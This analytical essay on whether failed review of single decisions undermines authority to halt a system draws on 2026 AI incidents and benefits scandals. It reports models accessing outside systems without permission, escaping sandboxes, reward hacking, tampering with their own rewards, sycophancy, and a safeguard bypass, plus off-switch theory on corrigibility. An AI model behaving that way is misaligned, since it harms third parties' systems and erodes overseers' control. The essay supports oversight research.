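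The standard tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the designers, though, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

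OpenAI's training method helps explain why the numbers were misleading. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new score probably encouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI thinks the update's combined changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests also largely measured whether users liked the answers. Collecting more ratings would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have revealed that their approval was part of the problem.

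OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched how people used the model over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could act without first understanding the fault because they had a working older version to go back to. Few of the government agencies in the earlier cases could have replaced a faulty system so easily.

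This case suggests that decisions about a whole system shouldn't always rest on aggregate evidence. A few people who read individual conversations noticed something that the statistics didn't show, much as the call workers in Allegheny County knew things about a family that the risk score didn't reflect. But the designers were using a sample of answers to judge the model, not approving or rejecting single answers.

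This case doesn't show that a tester's instinct is usually better than a test. OpenAI wrote about the release because it failed. If testers had felt uneasy about ten other updates that turned out to be fine, the public would probably never have heard about it. Feedback from many users also helped to expose the fault after the release. OpenAI drew a fairly modest lesson and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

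OpenAI's tests missed problems again in 2026, but this time the company found them before the public did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which a limited group used inside the company. The group saw new kinds of failure, and OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to design new tests.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

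In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission during training or testing by the companies or their partners. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both developers responded by halting some of their own work, a decision each company made itself.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Condition for restarting |
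| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face incident and, separately, signs that a coming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
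| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | A public release planned for October | No known end | Not known |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models' unauthorised access during outside evaluations | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | New automated monitoring, rules for outside evaluators, and manual review of some environments |

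OpenAI's first pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped the riskiest research jobs immediately after the incident and then checked each one before letting it resume. Like the head of the imaginary housing agency, OpenAI halted the work before diagnosing the problem.

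OpenAI also introduced a rule for future halts. If its automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it's a false alarm. If the teams can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Australia's employment department took almost ten months to pause its unlawful benefit cancellations, partly because it was waiting for firmer legal advice. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the lack of a firm answer would have been a reason to pause. But the rule depends on staff who may not want to interrupt an expensive training run. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

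OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Less than three weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error to access the internet, and the company paused again.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. It also reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

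The second pause was useful because it gave OpenAI time to find real weaknesses. Those weaknesses also make the August restart look premature, since OpenAI had just spent weeks making its research environments more secure and agents could still get out of them. Neither company is known to have announced another training pause by December 2026.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September but held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

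The decision is surprising because OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. In one set of tests, OpenAI tempted its models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If a later version had trouble staying within its limits, a developer can't assume that an improvement in one model will carry over to the next.

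Shelving a model before release is much easier than withdrawing it afterwards, because no customers depend on it. But shelving offers less protection than it seems to, because a model the public can't use may still do harm if staff keep running it. The incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that a misaligned model can cause damage during internal development.

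### How Anthropic repaired its training

Anthropic had been changing how it trained its models for months before the summer incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, during training, a model called Mythos Preview began leaving notes for "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had produced them.

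This is retraining in the literal sense. It wasted relatively little work because staff noticed the problem early. If they had noticed it only at the end, they would have had to throw away much more work or try to correct a finished model.

By spring, Anthropic staff were producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than anyone could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to its main environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that didn't work or that a model could cheat on, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

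Even then, the process relied partly on case-by-case review. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person decided whether each flag was right. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A wrong decision about one environment could influence everything the model did later. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

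To find out how much these faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. Anthropic put publicly available models of its own through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly. The experiment supports Anthropic's view that repairing training environments reduces dangerous behaviour. However, the model was trained on an unusually high concentration of bad environments, and Anthropic was testing its own explanation of its own incidents.

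The repairs didn't prevent the incidents. Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and later wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Evaluators now have to isolate the model, tell it what it may and may not do, and monitor it as it works.

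By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this pause as smaller than OpenAI's. That is probably right, although Anthropic didn't say how much of its training had stopped.

### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline?

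Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, but three days later neither was available. They shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations working on defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way of checking nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

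The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, described it as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

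The legal authority was questionable too. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, even though its order covered nearly all foreigners. Users of Fable 5 also receive only its answers, not the model itself, so it's doubtful that anything has been exported. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

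Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the export bureau, defended the decision. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that this kind of letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as S&P Global reported. The government can therefore act quickly, but fewer people can object before it does.

The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that the Amazon researchers found, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the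 government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

A halt based on limited evidence is easy to defend when it does little harm, as with a pause in sending debt letters. This halt cut off every customer over a fault that may have been minor. It did get the safeguard improved, and it took effect even though the company that owned the model opposed it, but it depended on what the government wanted. Rozenshtein writes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials did ask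 OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners.

Anthropic doesn't object in principle to the government having such a power, but it wants a statutory process with fair and clear rules. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models come closer to that.

### Promises to pause and to let outsiders in

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

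Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place and the others carry on, the careful developer falls behind, and the most powerful models may then come from companies that take less care. This is a reasonable worry about a year-long pause but a much weaker objection to a two-week one, and OpenAI was still able to announce on 1 September that Astra would be available soon. The argument also doesn't apply to every danger. If a company's model is breaking into other people's computers, stopping the model helps those people whatever the company's competitors are doing.

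Anthropic now distinguishes between a company slowing its own work for safety and an industry slowing down together. It says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate a slowdown. It doesn't explain in the same post what it would do alone without such an agreement, which is the situation the old promise covered.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could see problems that an auditor who visits after an incident would miss. But unless they can also order a halt, they would have what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access without causal power.

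Later that month, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law, though doing so might embarrass it.

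### Would the companies stop when it cost them more?

The halts of 2026 are good evidence that developers can stop their own systems and will sometimes do so even when it is expensive and delays their work. OpenAI announced its August pause while it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the two companies' different approaches to safety could give them different release schedules. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face incident alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In the spring, Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

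Developers also acted much faster than the agencies behind Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They controlled the technology directly and didn't have to change a law or persuade another department. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety, so he could plausibly present the August pause as keeping that promise.

But the pauses came after the harm. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover all the training and internal use in which models had access to tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the incident, but it apparently wasn't applying them to its own research. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluations, after they had run. It began the investigation that uncovered its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one.

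The financial incentives are also mixed for a company about to sell shares. Delaying a model loses it money, but a second attack on somebody else's systems could lose it far more, and investors may like to see that it can control its products. If so, a two-week pause after a highly publicized incident was in OpenAI's interest, and we can infer little from it about what the company would do if the danger were less visible or the pause had to last a year. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

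OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a somewhat harder test because it has no known end date, but the company already had the first Astra to sell. A better test would be a company giving up its best model for many months while a competitor released a similar one. No developer is known to have done that voluntarily.

OpenAI also set the conditions for its own restarts and decided when it had met them. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired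 every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

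## Does failed review of single decisions show that authority over the system will fail too?

Failed review of single decisions does not by itself show that authority over the system will fail. The experiments on reviewers show that people often can't tell whether a single output is wrong, at least with the time and information they usually get. The people in charge of a system can often learn that it is failing without judging each output. But they need a source of that information and must be willing to act on it, and some of the problems that undermine case-by-case review can undermine this too.

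The inference from one level to the other looks like this:

1. People often fail to catch errors in single outputs.
2. Correcting a system takes the same ability as catching errors in its outputs.
3. Therefore, the right to correct a system is worth little.

Good evidence supports the first premise, except where reviewers have better information than the system, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. The second premise is true of only some ways of correcting a system.

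### Who argues this about AI?

Few people explicitly argue that if review of single decisions fails, authority over the system will fail too. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) comes closest, in an argument about AI systems much more capable than people. It starts with institutions that already know more than their overseers, such as central banks. Legislators can compare inflation with the bank's target, question its leaders and replace them. These checks still work when the bank's reasoning is obscure.

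Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, which people have the constitutional power to suspend or dissolve. The overseers could no longer judge the system's performance for themselves. Explanation, questioning and sanctions all depend on that judgement, so they would weaken together. This resembles the second premise, because it makes several institutional powers depend on one ability.

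However, Rost applies the argument only where the gap in ability is "radical", meaning that overseers can't evaluate the system well enough to keep the usual checks working. The conclusion is therefore partly true by definition, and the difficult question is which systems have reached that point. Separately, Rost thinks corrigibility would fail because it would require a superintelligent system to accept limits it could overcome.

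Two other works support the second premise for one kind of correction, retraining on human judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI to do safety research, argues that when a task is hard to supervise, a person's approval doesn't show that the answer is correct, so training a model to win approval isn't enough. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that if an AI assistant leads people to repeat the model's errors, their feedback may reward those errors. The second premise is right here, because developers change the system using verdicts on single outputs, and bad verdicts will lead to bad changes. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings probably had this effect on GPT-4o.

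### Who replies?

People who want corrigible AI usually value the power to correct it because they expect to make mistakes. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes corrigibility as a safety net that would let developers test and improve an AI in dangerous settings, knowing that it wasn't looking for ways to subvert them. Its outlook for getting this property through training is pessimistic, because training might produce only behaviour that looks corrigible in tests. But that concern is about whether the system would accept correction, not whether people would know when to correct it.

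*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on AI alignment, describes two ways to succeed. Developers could make an AI so good that nobody ever wants to stop it, or one that people can stop and redirect if it goes wrong. The second plan requires somebody to notice that the AI has gone wrong, but not necessarily as it makes each decision. A person who couldn't judge any of the thousand commands an AI agent has run may still understand when another company calls to say the agent broke into its servers.

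This reply works for faults with visible consequences, provided that the harm done before people notice is tolerable and they can still stop the system. It helps little if the first visible consequence is a disaster.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts that reviewing outputs misses errors. Testing before release can't cover everything an agent might do either, because developers design agents to work out their own steps in many settings. The paper therefore argues for closer human supervision while agents are running. So the errors that review misses can also be a reason to give people more control over the process.

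### What Green claims, and what he proposes

Green's article on human oversight policies does not support the inference that authority over the system will fail too, because it covers only the review of single decisions. In his first footnote, Green defines "human oversight" as human judgement "at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision". He distinguishes this from institutional ways for people to govern algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces.

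Green's remedy is institutional oversight, which requires agencies to justify an algorithm and obtain public approval before they use it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It must consider whether the use is so harmful that governments should never allow it, which is Green's view of facial recognition by police. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

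| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

Before people work with the algorithm, the agency must test whether they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency has to prove that oversight works, and everyone should assume it fails until then.

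In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve the report. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval.

A public approval process might have stopped Robodebt before it began, because anyone who knew social security law could have objected to income averaging. But the officials who left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal might have left it out of a public report too.

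Institutional oversight is authority over a whole system, used before an agency adopts it. Green wants agencies to plan how they will monitor the system after adoption, for instance by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities, but the two stages he proposes don't give anyone the power to order a halt if the results are bad.

That is a serious gap, because a system can become faulty after its approval. Australia's software for cancelling benefits had been running for almost four years when Parliament changed the law in 2022 and made some of the cancellations unlawful, a conflict that no assessment in 2018 could have found.

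Green's advice to stop using algorithms that can't be fixed only works if somebody has the power to halt them and uses it, so his work isn't evidence that this power is worth little.

### What an audit can find

Suppose a benefits agency makes 20,000 decisions a week and 20% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the 4,000 errors, they stop 1,200 and miss 2,800, which leaves the people affected poorly protected.

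Now suppose the agency also picks 400 of the week's decisions at random and its auditors work out the right answer in each case. They should find about 80 errors:

standard error = √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

95% range = 20% ± (1.96 × 2 percentage points) ≈ 16% to 24%

About 95 out of 100 such audits would estimate an error rate between 16% and 24%, or 3,200 to 4,800 wrong decisions a week. The auditors can't say which of the other 19,600 decisions are wrong, but the agency head can suspend the system without knowing that.

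Auditors can also take more care than reviewers. In the imaginary housing agency, reading every decision takes 80 officers, who each read fifty a day and have less than ten minutes for each one. Ten auditors working a 40-hour week could spend an hour on each of the 400 cases, which leaves time to telephone the claimant or ask an employer for payslips. People who do badly as reviewers might therefore still do well as auditors.

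Even inaccurate auditors can be useful. The table shows how many of the 400 cases they would mark as wrong, on average, under a bad system and under a fairly good one.

| Auditors | 20% of decisions are wrong | 1% of decisions are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find every error | 80 | 4 |
| Find 30% of errors | 24 | About 1 |
| Find 30% of errors and also reject 5% of correct decisions | 40 | About 21 |
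| Share the mistake behind all the errors | 0 | 0 |

Auditors who find only 30% of errors would put the error rate at 6% when it is actually 20%, but they could still tell the bad system from the good one. If they also reject some correct decisions, the agency needs to know how many cases they would reject under a good system. It could find out by giving them test cases with known answers.

The reviewers' overrides can serve the same purpose. In this example, reviewers stop 1,200 decisions a week, but they would stop about 60 if only 1% of decisions were wrong. Anyone tracking the weekly count would easily notice a sudden rise from 60 to 1,200. Reviewers who fail to protect most claimants can therefore still give the agency head a clear sign of errors.

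Some faults can be detected only from aggregate evidence. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which people monitor across many decisions over days or weeks.

### When audits fail

An audit can't catch a mistake that the auditors share with the system. Suppose an auditor in the Robodebt department had believed that income averaging was acceptable. She would have recalculated the false debt of A$5,525, got the same answer and marked it correct. Auditing 4,000 cases instead of 400 would only have made the department more confident. Australia's employment department had this problem when its quality checks assumed that the process for cancelling benefits was lawful.

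Sometimes nobody can find out whether the system's answer was right. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, no one learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Auditors can check that the software used the right criminal record, but not whether its prediction for that defendant was right.

Random audits are also bad at finding rare errors. If an audit of 400 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (3 ÷ 400), or 150 wrong decisions a week. That rate might be acceptable for small payments but not if each error gets a family evicted. The agency would need a larger sample or a separate check on the decisions that could do the most harm.

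How the agency chooses and presents cases also matters. A common way to save effort is to send people only the cases where the AI has low confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that this may exclude wrong answers in which the AI has high confidence. It also cites a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

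Finally, an agency has to want to know the results. Carney thinks in-house checks, such as random audits, can detect more problems than outside review. But he warns that relying on them takes "heroic optimism" about the bureaucracy's ability and commitment to correct itself.

### How the two levels can fail together

If an agency doesn't audit its decisions, the people with authority over the system depend on others to catch single errors through complaints, appeals and overrides. Failed review of single decisions is then much stronger evidence that authority over the system will fail too.

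Suppose people appeal 1 in 2,000 wrong decisions, about the rate Carney estimated for Robodebt. The 4,000 errors a week would then lead to two appeals a week. A tribunal could decide both correctly and leave 3,998 errors in place. So few appeals might also make the system look as if it is working well.

The appeals could still be informative over a longer period. An error rate of 20% would produce about 104 appeals in a year, compared with about five at 1%. But someone would have to collect them and recognise the common fault. According to a British study that Carney cites, the UK has almost no way of turning individual appeals into corrections of systemic errors.

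Appeals are also slow. Australia's social security department allows 49 days just for the internal review that comes before the tribunal. At 20,000 decisions a week, the imaginary agency would make another 140,000 decisions in that time, including 28,000 wrong ones.

Some causes of failed review also directly affect authority over the system. A reviewer may defer to the software because it seems more objective than she is, and her manager may do the same. Michigan officials were still praising MiDAS for finding fraud just after ending its automatic fraud findings.

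Budget pressure also affects both reviewers and the leaders who can stop the system. A department that automates to save money may give reviewers too little time, and its leaders have a financial reason to keep the system running. Officials needed to find savings in Robodebt and to fund fraud work in the Dutch scandal.

The third shared cause is false security. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A power to halt the system can have the same effect if nobody intends to use it. Parliament may approve a riskier system because a minister can switch it off, and reviewers may check less carefully because they assume someone is watching the whole system.

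Green also says that even if reviewers caught every error, their presence would make it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't use an unjust system at all. A power to halt the system, even if used well, could have the same effect.

### What is a power to halt worth?

A simple formula can separate these problems:

value of the power = w[psH − (1 − p)fB] − C

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
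| p | Chance that the system is harmful | 0.2 |
| s | Chance that overseers detect the harm if it is | 0.7 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm if the system is harmless | 0.1 |
| H | Harm avoided by halting a harmful system | €50 million |
| B | Benefit lost by halting a harmless system | €10 million |
| w | Chance that those in charge act on an alarm | 0.9 |
| C | Cost of false security | €1 million |

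The part in brackets is the average benefit if somebody acts on every alarm. C is outside the brackets because people relax their other precautions whether or not anyone ever uses the power. In the example:

benefit if someone always acts = (0.2 × 0.7 × €50 million) − (0.8 × 0.1 × €10 million) = €6.2 million

value of the power = (0.9 × €6.2 million) − €1 million = €4.58 million

If the overseers are as bad at detecting a harmful system as the reviewers were at catching errors, s falls to 0.3 and the benefit in brackets drops to €2.2 million. The power is then worth €0.98 million, which is much less than before but still enough to make it worth having.

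If the overseers are good at detecting harm but the chance that anyone acts (w) falls to 5%, the power is worth −€0.69 million. Even perfect detection, with no false alarms, would only raise the value to −€0.5 million, because the findings would still rarely lead to action. With the original detection rates, the power is worth having only if w is above about 0.16.

These results depend on invented numbers, and the formula leaves out important factors. A late halt avoids less harm than an early one, so H should shrink with every month of delay. The chance of acting may also depend on the alarm, since leaders are more likely to stop a system when the harm is obvious or they would lose little by stopping it.

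Greater willingness to act isn't always good either. If the system is very useful and almost certainly harmless, the part in brackets can be negative, and someone who acts on every alarm will do more harm than good. The critics of the US government's order against Claude Fable 5 thought something like this had happened.

### Willingness in the two scandals

In Robodebt, lawyers and tribunal members repeatedly detected the fault, but w was close to zero for averaging until late 2019. False security also did harm, because ministers used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. By this formula, the government's power to halt Robodebt had negative value for most of the scheme's life.

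The Dutch case is similar from 2017 onward, after two clear warnings that the benefits office had mistreated parents. Before that, detection was a bigger part of the problem, because the office hadn't looked at whom its risk model was selecting.

Both scandals therefore support the conclusion that system-level authority may be worth little, but they barely support the argument for it. According to the second premise, people fail because they cannot recognise errors, but in these scandals the worst failures came after somebody had recognised them. Neither the experiments nor the scandals can show how often leaders ignore warnings, because the participants in the experiments had no system to stop, and faults that officials fix quickly rarely become scandals.

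Many reforms help overseers detect problems but do not make them more willing to act. A 2025 Australian law requires agencies to assist the Ombudsman and gives him more access to their records. Carney welcomes the law but doubts that it is enough, because the Ombudsman had strong powers during Robodebt and did not use them.

One way to make people more willing to use the power is to give it to someone who doesn't benefit from the system. An agency head who halts the system loses the savings, while most of the harm she prevents would have fallen on other people. A court or regulator has less reason to favor the savings over preventing the harm.

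Another way is to make stopping the default. Rost describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. His power ended without anyone having to prove that he had abused it. Rost's imagined AI authority would also need regular reauthorisation. If approval for a benefits system expired every year, the system would stop unless officials renewed it. The risk is that renewal would become as routine as clicking "approve" on a single decision.

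### The off-switch game

In the formula, people already have a working off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would have a reason to let people keep that switch. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

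Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it costs her 10. Switching itself off is worth nothing. The other possibilities are:

acting at once = (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

asking someone who is always right = 0.6 × 10 = 6

asking someone who is wrong 30% of the time = (0.6 × 0.7 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.3 × 10) = 3

The robot does best by asking, even though the person makes mistakes. If she were wrong more than 40% of the time, it would do better to bypass her. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, asking is better only if she is wrong less often than the robot's plans are. If the robot were 90% sure of its plan, she could be wrong no more than 10% of the time.

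Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the child can't judge its driving, so the child shouldn't be given an off switch.

Later papers explore the same trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve a person better than one that always obeys, because the obedient robot is limited by her ability to make decisions.

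This research partly supports the second premise, since the switch becomes less valuable as the person's judgement gets worse. But her judgement doesn't have to be very good if the robot is unsure enough. The game also assumes that she acts on her judgement, so it has nothing corresponding to w. If she would never press the switch, asking her would be worth the same as acting at once, so the robot would have no reason to disable the switch even though it was useless.

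### Which evidence carries over?

The evidence about reviewers' accuracy also applies when people change a system by judging its outputs, as in retraining on human ratings, and when the same staff audit it hastily with the same information. It is much less relevant to the power to halt a system, because someone can learn that the system is failing from a good sample of its decisions, a count of overrides or the damage it has done.

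Evidence about shared mistakes applies almost completely to authority over the system. Michigan's investigators would have missed the wage-averaging error even if they had been auditors. The encouraging evidence from Allegheny County also applies, since auditors with independent records should have the same advantage as the call workers.

Green's warning about false security applies both to reviewing single decisions and to holding authority over the system, as the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt showed. The evidence about whether people are willing to use authority over a system applies directly, because it comes from people who already had that authority. It is the strongest reason to doubt that such authority will work, and it would be just as strong if reviewers of single decisions caught every error.

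None of this covers an AI system whose errors no overseer can recognise, even with plenty of time and after the damage is done. An alarm would then be as likely for a harmless system as for a harmful one, so s would equal f and acting on alarms would amount to halting systems at random. That would help only if not running the system were better on average. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a possible solution in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers and a person judges the criticisms, which should be easier than finding the flaws herself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubts that such methods will be enough, because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same hidden error. Ten favourable reports from similar AI systems might be worth little more than one. It is unknown whether people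 can keep s above f for such systems, and neither the experiments on reviewers nor the benefits scandals can settle it.
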